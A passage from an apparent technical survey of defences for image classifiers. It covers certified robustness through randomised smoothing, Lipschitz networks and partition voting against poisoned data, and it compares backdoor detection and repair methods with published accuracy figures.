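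4. If p is above one half, certify the Euclidean radius R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

Here Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. It is 0 for a probability of 0.5, about 1.28 for 0.9 and about 2.33 for 0.99. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

The formula assumes the worst possible base classifier. The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and the defender knows only that the classifier answers "cat" for at least 90% of the cloud. An attack moves the cloud's centre. Cohen and colleagues proved that the worst case is a flat boundary directly across the attack's path, with the other 10% of the cloud beyond it. That boundary is 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, from the centre. After any shorter move, the centre is still on the "cat" side, so more than half of the cloud is too,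 and "cat" still wins the vote.

They also proved that p alone cannot justify a larger radius. The smoothed classifier may well resist changes larger than the votes prove, because a real network's boundary is rarely in the worst place.

#### What a radius of 0.64 means for an image

If colour values run from 0 to 1, an attacker limited to a radius of 0.64 can change one value by just under two thirds of its range, or 100 values by 0.064 each, about 16 of the 255 brightness steps. Spreading the change evenly over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image allows only 0.64/√3,072 ≈ 0.012 per value, or about three steps. The same certificate therefore covers every attack with an ℓ∞ budget of just under 3/255, well short of the usual 8/255.

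The conversion weakens the guarantee more for larger images. A 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet image has 150,528 values, so a radius of 0.64 only guarantees resistance to changes of less than half a brightness step per value, smaller than any change an ordinary image file can store. Even so, this kind of conversion can give state-of-the-art ℓ∞ certificates, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026). Cohen and colleagues observe that high-resolution images stay recognisable under heavier noise, so a defender can partly compensate by raising σ.

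#### The cost of counting votes

Nobody can calculate the vote share exactly, so the defender must estimate it from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies to pick the likely winner and 100,000 fresh ones to calculate p, accepting a 0.1% chance that a certificate would be wrong. At that confidence, about 90,300 "cat" votes out of 100,000 establish that p is at least 0.9. With 90 votes out of only 100, the defender could establish only that p is at least about 0.78, which gives a radius of about 0.38.

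Sampling also caps the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the defender can certify a radius of at most about 3.8σ, or 1.9 when σ is 0.5. A larger σ raises the cap but hides more of the picture, so the classifier gets more images wrong.

In 2019, certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds. *RRISE* (2026) puts the total for the 50,000 standard test pictures at more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. A prediction without a radius is much faster. Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, although the system then abstained on 12% of ordinary images. An attacker can also cause abstentions by finding a change that leaves the vote almost evenly split. The certificate doesn't prevent this, because it guarantees only that no other class will win.

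The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radii are useful only if the base classifier can recognise noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) shows that certified accuracy drops sharply for networks trained only on clean images. Defenders either train on noisy images or put a diffusion model in front of the classifier to remove the noise. The second option resembles DiffPure, but the vote and the bound on p add a proof. However, the diffusion model can misjudge the noise, and according to *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), this lowers accuracy at larger radii.

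### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The table gives leading results from Hu and colleagues, who limit the Lipschitz constant, and from *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025). The smoothing rows show a method by Carlini and others that combines a diffusion model with a fixed noise level. Sun and colleagues ran it for comparison with their own method. All radii are Euclidean.

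| Test | Method | Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Work per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz network | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% | One pass |
| CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz network | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% | One pass |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing, σ = 0.25 | 0.5 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 10,000 copies |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 1.0 | 73.5% | 28.6% | 10,000 copies |
| ImageNet | Lipschitz network | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% | One pass |
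| ImageNet | Lipschitz network | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% | One pass |
| ImageNet | Smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 10,000 copies |
| ImageNet | Smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 1.0 | 74.4% | 52.4% | 10,000 copies |

Smoothing is far ahead on ImageNet, and its results there have improved since 2019, when Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5 and 37% at 1.0. But each of the 10,000 copies has to pass through a diffusion model with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 305 million. On CIFAR-10, with smaller models, smoothing took about 14 seconds per image on a fast consumer graphics card.

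Lipschitz networks take little compute to run and have improved with scale. At a radius of 1.0, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt certified 22.4% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 14.2% for an earlier design with 51 million parameters. The CIFAR-10 version also needed generated training images, because larger models overfitted without them. More data may not improve results much further, since Brau and colleagues cite a finding that each doubling of the training set adds only about 5% to certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

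Sun and colleagues designed their method to avoid choosing a single σ. One smoothed classifier picks a noise level for each image, and a second uses it to label the image. The certified radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii, because an attack that changed the noise level could also change the label. The method beat earlier ones that vary the noise, but a fixed σ of 0.5 did better on ImageNet at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. Varying the noise worked better at larger radii. At 2.0, the new method certified 17.0% of images and the fixed σ certified none.

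Other researchers have tried to reduce the number of copies. Zargarbashi and colleagues replace the vote count with a check that takes one pass and is tuned on a set of ordinary images. In their ImageNet test at a radius of 0.14, 56.1% of inputs passed the check, while full smoothing certified 70.1%. However, the guarantee holds only on average. In that test, the check was guaranteed to approve a prediction changed by an attack for at most 5% of inputs. The guarantee doesn't cover any particular image, so an attacker who can choose which image to alter may succeed more often than the average.

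Lin and colleagues report speed-ups of up to 494 times on small devices. They argue that their certificates remain valid, but they calculate the votes from a linear approximation of the network instead of running it on noisy copies of the input. The certificates therefore depend on how accurate that approximation is, and it is likely to become less accurate as the noise grows.

### Do proofs end the cycle of attack and repair?

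The case for proofs is that other defences have repeatedly been broken. Brau and colleagues describe a cycle in which a defence works against known attacks until someone improves the attack, as happened to diffusion purification and to all thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues tested. A better attack cannot defeat a correct certificate. Even an attacker who knows everything about a smoothed classifier except the random noise it will draw cannot change a certified label within the certified radius, apart from a small chance of sampling error.

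That protection comes with lower accuracy. At a Euclidean budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the leading RobustBench model labels 87.28% of images correctly under attack, while the smoothed classifier in the table has a certified accuracy of 57.0%. Part of the gap may be robustness in the smoothed classifier that its certificate does not capture, and part may be weaknesses in the leading model that no attack has yet exposed. Nobody knows how large each part is.

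A more basic objection is that attackers need not stay within a norm bound, and Zhang and colleagues note that a visible sticker often works just as well. If a 5-by-5-pixel sticker moves each of its 75 colour values by half its range, the change has a Euclidean length of about 4.3. That is nearly seven times the 0.64 in the worked example, and larger than any radius in the table. Proofs exist for other kinds of change. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes smoothing methods that certify regions of other shapes, and Brau and colleagues cite a certificate for text that counts edits instead of measuring distance. But the defender has to decide in advance which kind of change to certify against, and an attacker can use another kind.

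Larger radii would not always be better either. Some of the attacked pictures in Bartoldson and colleagues' study looked like a different class to the people who took part, and a certificate that covered one of those pictures would guarantee the wrong answer.

A certificate can also be wrong because of errors in the software that computes it. Brau and colleagues describe how a check of one well-known certifier found exploitable errors. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance. One common source of error is an algorithm that approaches the Lipschitz constant L from below. Stopping it early makes the estimate of L too small and every certified radius too large.

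These objections limit the case for proofs without refuting it. A certificate settles whether an attack exists inside one region, but attackers can respond by working outside it. Proofs are therefore most valuable when the limit they assume on attacks is close to one that attackers really face.

### Voting against poisoned data

Poisoning offers a more natural limit, because a defender can reason directly about the number of training examples an attacker can insert or remove. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data so that it can certify predictions against up to a given number of these changes.

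A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of k parts. For images, the part number can be the remainder when the sum of the pixel values is divided by k. The defender trains a separate model on each part, and the models vote on every new input. Because the rule depends only on the example itself, inserting one example never moves another to a different part. Each insertion or removal therefore affects one part, one model and at most one vote. The training must also be repeatable, with a fixed order and fixed random seeds, or models trained on untouched parts might change their votes too.

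Suppose 250 models vote on a picture, with 150 for "cat", 60 for "dog" and the rest spread over other classes. The attacker's best move is to turn a "cat" vote into a "dog" vote, which reduces the lead of 90 by two. After m such changes, "cat" has 150 − m votes and "dog" has 60 + m. "Cat" stays ahead as long as

150 − m > 60 + m, or m < 45.

After 44 changes, "cat" leads 106 to 104. After 45, the classes tie at 105 each. The prediction therefore stays "cat" after up to 45 insertions or removals if ties go to "cat", and up to 44 if ties go to "dog". Altering an example counts as a removal and an insertion, which may affect two parts, so the certificate covers only 22 altered examples under either tie rule.

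Using more parts allows larger certificates, up to k/2 changes for k parts, but leaves each model with less training data. In Levine and Feizi's tests on CIFAR-10, 50 parts gave each model about 1,000 images. Single models were 56.39% accurate, and their vote was 70.16% accurate. For half of the test images, the vote was correct and certain to stay correct after nine insertions or removals, equal to 0.018% of the training set. With 250 parts, the vote's clean accuracy fell to 55.65%, and the number of changes that half of the test images were certain to withstand fell to five. With 1,000 parts, the vote was right less than half the time.

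The method does much better if the attacker can change only labels. Each model can then learn from all the images without their labels, and take labels only from its own part of the data. With 1,000 parts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89.02%, and the predictions for half of the test images withstood 392 changed labels.

According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee can extend to backdoors, as long as the trigger would not fool the models without poisoning. The condition is needed because the certificate compares the vote on a triggered image with the vote that models trained on clean data would have given on the same image.

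Later work, such as *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), has improved the certificates by using each example to train several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that partition voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that its conjecture is true and the models learn from as few examples as any method could. If so, there may be little more to gain from changing how the models vote, and large improvements will have to come from models that need less training data.

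## How can a classifier be protected from poisoned training data?

Partition voting guarantees that a few poisoned examples cannot change a prediction, but it greatly reduces accuracy. Most defenders give up the guarantee and try to remove the poison before training, keep the network from learning it, or repair the network afterwards. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. Nearly 60% proposed checks or repairs after training, 33% proposed changes to the training itself, and very few proposed acting on the data beforehand.

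### Why backdoors are easy to plant

The single-neuron model by Seddik and Seddik helps to explain why a faint trigger in a few examples can be enough. Their neuron computes

f(x) = w · x + (β/2)(u · x)² + c.

The term w · x is a linear classifier. The squared term measures how far the input lies along a direction u, and β sets its weight. On clean data, training leaves β at zero. A trigger of strength α shifts the poisoned examples along one fixed direction, and training can then lower the loss by aligning u with the trigger so that the squared term detects it.

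When the poisoned share π is small, β grows in proportion to πα², where α is the trigger's strength. The squared response to a triggered input grows with α², so the detector's effect on the output grows with πα⁴, compared with πα² in a linear model. Doubling the trigger's strength therefore multiplies the effect by 16 with the detector and by 4 without it. In a simulation based on the statistics of handwritten 3s and 8s, with 1% of one digit poisoned, the same trigger succeeded 97% of the time against the neuron and 15% of the time against the linear model. A defender who estimates the risk from a linear model will therefore greatly overestimate how visible a trigger must be to work.

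Poisoned examples share a trigger, so they tend to cluster inside the network, and the network tends to learn them early. Many defences try to detect poisoned examples by one of these signs.

### Before the final training run: outlier tests

Spectral signatures, a method from 2018, looks for the cluster:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Take all the examples with one label, such as "cat", and record the network's internal features for each.
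3. Find the direction v in which these features vary most around their average, h̄.
4. Score each example by (v · (h − h̄))², where h is its list of features.
5. Delete the highest-scoring examples and train a new network.

Suppose 1,000 images are labelled "cat" and 100 of them are poisoned. Clean images have a variance of 1 in every direction, and the trigger shifts the poisoned ones by 6 along one direction. Along that direction, the average moves from 0 to 0.6 and the variance rises to 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 6² = 4.24, so the method selects that direction. An image at the centre of the clean group then scores 0.6² = 0.36, and one at the centre of the poisoned group scores 5.4² = 29.16.

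If the trigger shifts images by only 1, the variance is 1.09. An ordinary difference, such as the one between black and tabby cats, could easily produce more variation than that. The test would then delete images of unusual cats and keep the poisoned images.

The features can also be the problem, because they come from a network trained on the poisoned data. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, measured how much this matters. They used an attack called FLIP, which changes 3% of the labels in CIFAR-10 but none of the images. The network trained on these labels classifies 99.7% of triggered images from one class as the attacker's chosen class. To find the wrong labels, they checked how many of each image's nearest neighbours had a different label.

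AUROC measures the chance that this check rates a random poisoned example as more suspicious than a random clean one. For an attack that labels dogs as cats, the AUROC was 0.546 with features from the poisoned network, barely better than guessing. It was 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public image network that was not trained on these labels. The poisoned network had learned to place the mislabelled dogs among the cats, so their neighbours no longer showed that the labels were wrong.

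Better features also let a defender throw away less good data. SPECTRE, a refinement of spectral signatures, stopped a version of the attack that makes a network classify trucks as deer, but it deleted 20% of every class. A check that compared DINOv2 features with class averages deleted 6% and produced a more accurate and safer network. But on three harder pairs of classes, about a quarter of the attack survived this check, and an attacker who knew the scoring code could get past it.

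Dey and Islam also warn against choosing a defence by its detection score. Confident Learning, a method for finding label errors, had a higher AUROC than their check on two of the four pairs. But after retraining, the dog-to-cat attack succeeded 2.6 times as often with Confident Learning as with their check.

### Before training: Meta-Sift

Many defences need a set of images known to be clean. Meta-Sift (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tries to extract such a set from the poisoned data. It relies on the difference between clean and poisoned examples. For instance, a network trained on correctly labelled cats and dogs will have a high loss on a picture of a dog labelled "cat".

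The method therefore looks for the split of the data in which training on one part gives the highest loss on the other:

maximise over B the sum of L(θ_B, z) over all examples z outside B.

Here θ_B is the weights of a network trained on the subset B. The subset must contain the same number of examples from each class. It must also contain most of the data, because the method assumes that most examples are clean.

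Trying every split would take far too long, so the program gives each example a weight between 0 and 1. A small second network calculates this weight from the example's loss. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on all the data for one pass, with every weight equal to one.
2. For each batch, make a trial update to the classifier. Adjust the second network so that the examples with low weights are the ones with high loss, then update the classifier using the new weights.
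3. Repeat the process from different random starting points to get several pairs of networks.
4. Crop, rotate, flip and blur each image at random, average the weights that the pairs assign to it, and keep the highest-weighted images in each class.

The random changes in the last step help because a clean image tends to keep a high weight under all of them.

On CIFAR-10, Zeng and colleagues used Meta-Sift to select 1,000 images under each of twelve attacks, and none of the selected images was poisoned. Older methods often did worse than choosing at random. One flags examples with an unusually low loss early in training. Under random label flipping, its "clean" set contained about four and a half times as much poison as a random sample, presumably because wrong labels with no shared trigger are hard to learn, so their loss stays high.

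Finding 1,000 clean images is much easier than finding all the poisoned ones. On a traffic-sign dataset, Meta-Sift's precision under one clean-label attack stayed high only when it selected up to about 2,000 images, or 5% of the data. Another group used Meta-Sift's ranking to delete the 1,000 lowest-ranked CIFAR-10 images, which removed at most 105 of 500 poisoned ones on average. Meta-Sift was not designed for this use, but the result shows that finding a good clean sample doesn't make the rest of the dataset safe.

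### Before training: cleaning from 22 verified examples

That test comes from *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026), which proposes using confirmed poisons as well as clean images. In its standard setting on CIFAR-10, an expert has verified 20 clean images, two from each class, and two poisoned images. These 22 examples are too few to train a detector, so SAGE compares each remaining image with them directly.

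It first trains a network on a separate image collection to place images of the same class close together. It then gives each suspect image i a poison score:

gᵢ = Σⱼ exp(τ · sᵢⱼ) · gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ · sᵢⱼ).

The sums run over the verified examples. The number sᵢⱼ is the similarity between images i and j, and gⱼ is 1 for a verified poison and 0 for a clean image. A larger τ gives the closest matches more influence. SAGE deletes every image that scores 0.5 or more.

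For example, suppose τ is 10 and an image has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisons and 0.5 to all 20 clean examples. Each poison gets a weight of e⁹ ≈ 8,103 and each clean image gets e⁵ ≈ 148, so the score is 16,206/19,174, or about 0.85. If the similarity to the poisons were 0.7, the score would be about 0.42 and the image would stay in the training set.

Against three attacks designed to make a classifier mislabel one chosen image, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average and held attack success to 5% or less. It deleted under 2% of the training set, although between a third and a half of the deleted images were clean. A rival method, EPIC, had to delete about 20,000 of the 50,000 training images to hold one of these attacks to the same 5% success rate, while SAGE deleted about 900.

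Clean-label backdoors were harder to stop. Four such attacks succeeded 90% to 94% of the time without a defence and 13% to 46% of the time after cleaning. A method called FLARE weakened the backdoors more in every case, but it reduced accuracy on clean inputs to around 50%.

The figure of 22 examples also understates the work. Poisoned images made up 1% of the data, so an expert who checked images at random would have to examine about 200 to find two, and would have to recognise them. The method suits a defender who already knows about an attack and has traced part of it. Han and colleagues did not test adaptive attacks, but they describe a plausible one in which the attacker makes the poisons so varied that finding two of them gives little help in finding the rest.

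### During training: examples learned too fast

A defender who controls training can track how quickly the network learns each example. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) treats the examples whose loss falls fastest early in training as suspect, then trains the network to unlearn them. HARVEY, a newer method from *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026), also deliberately learns the backdoor to isolate the poisoned examples.

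Some clean examples are easy to learn too, so this approach can lower accuracy when there is no attack. When Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied ABL to unpoisoned CIFAR-10 data in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, clean accuracy fell from 91.19% to 70.35%.

Their own method adds a shallow branch that runs alongside the main network from the input to the final classifier, so the defender doesn't need to sort the examples. A trigger is simpler to learn than the shape of a cat, and its effect on the gradient is similar in every poisoned image, so the shallow branch learns it first. After training, the defender removes the branch, which should also remove the backdoor.

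During training, the system combines the two branches' predictions:

P(x) = w₁ · P_main(x) + w₂ · P_decoy(x).

The weights add up to one, and the less certain branch gets the larger weight. If the decoy has already learned an easy picture of a cat, its uncertainty might be 0.1 and the main network's 0.9. The main network then gets 90% of the weight and can learn the picture too.

This rule alone would also let the main network learn the backdoor. To prevent this, extra terms in the loss push the branches' features and predictions apart after the first pass through the data, and keep the decoy learning in the direction it has started. For a poisoned image, the decoy becomes confident in the attacker's class, while the main network shifts towards a different class.

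The method needs no trusted data. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it lowered the average success rate of ten attacks from 94.54% to 0.44%, and clean accuracy from 94.50% to 93.44%. Training a smaller network this way took 27% longer than ordinary training.

#### Testing the decoy against attackers who know about it

Zhu and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks, each of which optimised the triggers on a substitute network:

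| Attacker's aim | Attack success before | With the decoy defence |
|---|---|---|
| Make poisoned images slow to learn | 99.99% | 0% |
| Stop the decoy branch from learning them | 99.84% | 0.01% |
| Make their features resemble those of clean images | 80.84% | 1.90% |

These results may reflect weak attacks rather than an effective decoy. Zhu and colleagues report that the optimised triggers did not carry over well to a freshly trained network. Training an undefended network from scratch on the same poisoned data would show whether the attacks succeed without the decoy.

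The defence also depends on the size of the decoy. Against WaNet, an attack whose trigger is a slight warping of the image, a decoy of two blocks held attack success to 1.33%, compared with 81.71% for one block and 80.41% for three. A smaller decoy could not capture the trigger, and a larger one became so confident that the main network got too much weight and learned the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues have a rule that sets the size from the main network's design, but a defender who doesn't know the attack can't check whether the size is right.

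### After training: reconstructing the trigger

Someone who downloads a finished network may have neither the training data nor any control over training. Neural Cleanse, from 2019, needs only the network and some clean images. It looks for a shortcut into each class by solving

minimise over m and p the average of L(θ, (1 − m) · x + m · p, t) + λ · Σ|m|.

Here t is the class under test, p is a pattern, and m is a mask that sets how much of the pattern replaces each pixel. The loss is low when the classifier assigns all the patched images to class t, and the last term, weighted by λ, keeps the mask small.

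Suppose a search finds that a patch of nine pixels is enough to turn any picture into a "deer", while each of the other nine classes needs a patch of 90 to 110 pixels. This difference suggests a backdoor, and the nine-pixel patch is a rough copy of its trigger. The defender can paste the patch onto clean images, keep their correct labels, and train the network a little more on them so that it learns to ignore the pattern. With 1,000 clean images of traffic signs, Zeng and colleagues used this method to reduce the success rate of a BadNets backdoor from 97.4% to 18.8%.

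The search works best for a small, fixed patch. A trigger that spreads faintly over the whole picture needs a large mask, so its target class may not stand out from the others.

Other repairs, such as fine-pruning and Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), don't look for the trigger. Fine-pruning removes neurons that are rarely active on clean images, on the assumption that the backdoor uses some of them, and then retrains the network on clean data. NAD retrains a copy of the network on clean images and uses it as a teacher for the original. Zhu and colleagues tested both on a ResNet-18 and gave each method 2,500 clean images (5% of the data). Attacks still succeeded 20.63% of the time on average after fine-pruning and 10.31% after NAD, but NAD lowered accuracy on clean images more.

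*GARD* (2026) repairs models that learn from pairs of images and text, and its adaptive tests are better designed than those of the decoy method. In one test, the attacker repeatedly runs the repair on a copy of the model and trains the backdoor to survive it. In the other, the attacker suppresses the signal that guides the repair. These attackers train the model themselves, so the backdoor does not have to carry over to a new network. Their backdoors succeeded at least 97% of the time before the repair and less than 1% of the time after it. The defence's designers also created both attacks, so an independent test would still be useful.

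### Why clean-label triggers defeat many defences

In a dirty-label attack, the label of a poisoned picture contradicts its content. If the attacker pastes a patch on a picture of a dog and labels it "cat", the picture still resembles other dogs more than cats, and a network trained on clean data gives it a high loss. In a clean-label attack, the picture with the trigger does show a cat, so its features lie close to those of other cats and its neighbours have the same label.

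It also gives a weaker signal during training, because the network can learn to classify a poisoned image of a cat from the ears and fur as well as from the trigger. Zhu and colleagues describe a competition between these natural features and the trigger, which makes the backdoor harder to isolate.

Narcissus, a clean-label attack from 2023, makes defence harder by using a faint trigger that covers the whole image. The attacker optimises the trigger to push images strongly towards the target class, so it can reinforce what the network already associates with that class. The table shows Zhu and colleagues' results for Narcissus and for the dirty-label attack BadNets, using the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The ASD method repeatedly re-sorts the training data into clean and suspect examples.

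| Defence | Clean images needed | Success of BadNets | Success of Narcissus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 99.36% |
| Fine-pruning | 5% of the data | 1.92% | 50.43% |
| NAD | 5% of the data | 1.83% | 32.84% |
| ABL | None | 0.70% | 41.73% |
| ASD | 0.2% of the data | 1.09% | 92.23% |
| Decoy shortcut | None | 0.00% | 0.27% |

Unlike some other older methods, ESTI (2025) worked against Narcissus, reducing the attack's success rate to zero. However, SIG, another clean-label attack, still succeeded 92.32% of the time against ESTI, a weakness that a defender testing only against Narcissus would have missed.

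### What happened when other researchers tested the defences

Researchers test backdoor defences less thoroughly than evasion defences. By 2020, nearly all new evasion defences came with adaptive tests. Abad and colleagues found that only about 58% of 183 backdoor papers published between 2018 and 2025 considered an adaptive attacker. The share was about 67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences. Researchers evaluated about 73% of the defences on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but only about 20% of papers used ImageNet. The two most common test attacks, BadNets and Blended, date from 2017.

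Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own on 16 defences. They used five attacks: BadNets, Blended, WaNet, AdvDoor and Narcissus. They varied the network design and the share of poisoned data, from 0% to 20%, and tested on MNIST, ImageNet and CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The successful runs alone took over 170 days of computing time.

The best defence varied by dataset. The table includes two methods not yet described. In PDB, the defender plants a harmless backdoor to override the attacker's. Trap and Replace confines the attacker's backdoor to a part of the network that the defender can replace.

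| Test | Best balance | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | PDB and NAD | about 92–99% | about 10–18% |
| CIFAR-100, simpler triggers | PDB and NAD | about 60–70% | 1% or less |
| CIFAR-100, Narcissus | Trap and Replace | about 53% | about 22% |
| ImageNet | Meta-Sift | about 71% | 0.7% or less |

On ImageNet, only Meta-Sift kept attack success near zero while leaving the classifier accurate enough to be useful. The other defences either left the backdoor working or made the classifier too inaccurate to use. NAD, for instance, removed most of the classifier's accuracy on clean images. PDB, one of the best methods on the smaller datasets, did not finish within ten hours.

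Meta-Sift did poorly on CIFAR-100, where its clean accuracy was under 13% even with no poison in the data, and attack success reached 68.3% when 20% of the data was poisoned. The ImageNet tests used BadNets, Blended and WaNet, which all change labels. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a clean-label attacker who poisoned every picture in one class would control only about 0.1% of the data, less than the lowest share in the experiments. The study therefore does not show whether Meta-Sift would stop a clean-label backdoor at that scale.

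Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings, and they acknowledge that tuning would probably have improved several results. But a defender who doesn't know whether there is an attack, or which one, has little basis for tuning. In ten repeats of one experiment, attack success also varied widely by chance for more than half of the defences, so a single good run is weak evidence that a defence works.

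The study came out before SAGE, the decoy method and *GARD*. Zhu and colleagues did test their decoy on ImageNet, where it cut BadNets' success rate on the largest network from about 97% to at most 1.26%. However, the attacker in that test had fine-tuned a clean network on poisoned data, which makes the backdoor easier to separate than when a network is trained from scratch.

### Who can supply trusted data?

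The choice of defence depends as much on what the defender has as on the test scores.

| Method | What the defender needs | Trusted examples |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | The training data and a network trained on it | None |
| Meta-Sift | The training data, mostly clean | None |
| SAGE | The training data and a separate image collection | 20 clean and 2 poisoned |
| ABL, decoy shortcut | Control of training | None |
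| Neural Cleanse | The finished network | About 1,000 clean |
| Fine-pruning, NAD | The finished network | 5% of the training set in Zhu and colleagues' tests |

Defences that rely on trusted data need that data to be very clean. One detector that Zeng and colleagues tested caught 99.95% of poisoned images when its 100 trusted images were all clean, but only 3.11% when one of them was poisoned. Neural Cleanse normally cut attack success to 18.8%, but attack success was 62.7% when 30 of its 1,000 trusted images were poisoned. With I-BAU, a similar repair method, it rose from 12.6% to 81.8% with only eight poisoned images. Both methods retrain the network on the trusted images to remove its response to the trigger, and retraining on poisoned ones restores that response.

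The safest data is data the attacker could not have tampered with, such as photographs taken by the defender's own staff. Abad and colleagues also recommend designing defences around fresh examples of the same kind, since users of a downloaded network seldom have its original training data. A maker of road-sign classifiers could collect 1,000 photographs fairly easily, but a hospital would find it much harder to collect that many examples of a rare disease with confirmed diagnoses.

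If all the data comes from outside, someone has to select a clean part of it. Paying people to inspect it works better for wrong labels than for clean-label poison, most of which inspectors miss. Meta-Sift selects the data automatically. When it chose the 100 images for the detector, the detector caught 88.54% of BadNets poisons, compared with 89.27% with a truly clean set and 44.88% with a random one. It is therefore a reasonable source of trusted data against known attacks, but an attacker who knows about it could try to craft poisons that a cleanly trained network already has a low loss on.

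## How do the defences compare in cost, coverage and use?

No family of defences covers every stage at which an attacker can act. Filtering the training data does not stop anyone from perturbing an input later, and most defences against evasion assume that the training data has not been tampered with. The table compares the main families. Its figures come from tests on different models, so only large differences between rows are informative.

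| Family | Threat covered | Defender must control | Effect on clean accuracy | Extra cost in training; in use | Guarantee | Under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Evasion within the trained budget | Training | Average loss of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet | About nine times the work per step; none | None | Holds up best, at about 75% on CIFAR-10 |
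| Compression, smoothing filters | Fine-grained evasion | Inputs | Loss of 5.8 points in one ImageNet test | None; negligible | None | Mostly fails |
| Diffusion purification | Faint perturbations | Inputs | 88–92% left on CIFAR-10 | A diffusion model; dozens of passes | None | Far weaker than first reported |
| Detection | Evasion | Inputs, often the network too | False alarms | Usually small; usually small | None | Usually fails |
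| Randomised smoothing | Evasion within a radius | Inputs, usually training too | 74–87% left on CIFAR-10 | Noisy training or a denoiser; 10,000 passes | Yes, with a small chance of error | Holds within the radius |
| Lipschitz networks | Evasion within a radius | Design and training | 93% left on CIFAR-10, 41–57% on ImageNet | A special design; none | Yes | Holds within the radius |
| Partition voting | A limited number of poisoned examples | Data and training | 56–70% left on CIFAR-10 | Little; 50–250 passes | Yes | Holds up to the limit |
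| Data filtering | Poisoning | Training data | Small loss to near-total loss | Extra training runs; none | None | Few strong tests |
| Changes to training | Backdoors | Training | Loss of 1 to 21 points on CIFAR-10 | 27% more time for the decoy method; none | None | Few strong tests |
| Repair after training | Backdoors | The network and clean examples | Small loss to near-total loss | Brief retraining; none | None | Few strong tests |

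The choice of defence often depends first on what the defender controls, and only then on accuracy. A company that rents a classifier over the internet cannot retrain it, but can still compress or purify each image before sending it. It could even use randomised smoothing, which needs only the predicted labels, if it put a denoiser in front of the classifier and could make 10,000 queries per image.

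Partition voting uses 50 or more models, but each image belongs to only one part, so training all the models for one pass takes about as much computation as training a single network for one pass. Classifying an input takes more computation than with a single network, because every model has to run on it.

The verdict "few strong tests" differs from "fails" because many of the defences given it have never been tested against an adaptive attacker. Headline scores cannot replace such tests. Chattopadhyay and colleagues list eight defences made specifically for stickers and patches, with best results between 64.3% and 97.5%, but those results come from tests that used only two patch attacks.

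### The price in ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust models usually report clean accuracy without giving an ordinary model's accuracy for comparison. Bunzel's VanillaBench compares all 186 adversarially trained models on four RobustBench leaderboards with ordinary models. One comparison uses the most accurate ordinary model published by the end of the year in which the robust model was published. Another uses an ordinary model with the same architecture, or a closely related one if no figure exists for that exact architecture.

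| Test and budget | Robust models | Average clean accuracy | Average robust accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model by that year | Gap to same or similar architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 11.92 points | 7.59 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 7.70 points | 3.50 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 29.40 points | 17.47 points |
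| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 17.76 points | 8.52 points |

The same-year gap measures what someone gives up by choosing a robust model. It does not isolate the effect of adversarial training, because the best ordinary models also differ in design and often have more training data. The gap on ImageNet has narrowed from 25.0 points for models published in 2019 to 13.7 for those from 2024, and on CIFAR-10 from 12.4 to 8.1. The ten most robust models in each group do better than the average on all four tests, but trail the best ordinary model by 5.7 to 21.2 points.

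Matching models by architecture gives a better estimate of how much accuracy is lost to the training itself, though about half of the matches use a similar architecture rather than the same one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap shrinks to 14.0 points, based on just ten models, and the other gaps barely change. The ImageNet gap is probably too low, because Bunzel used ordinary models trained with their original recipes, and newer recipes produce more accurate models.

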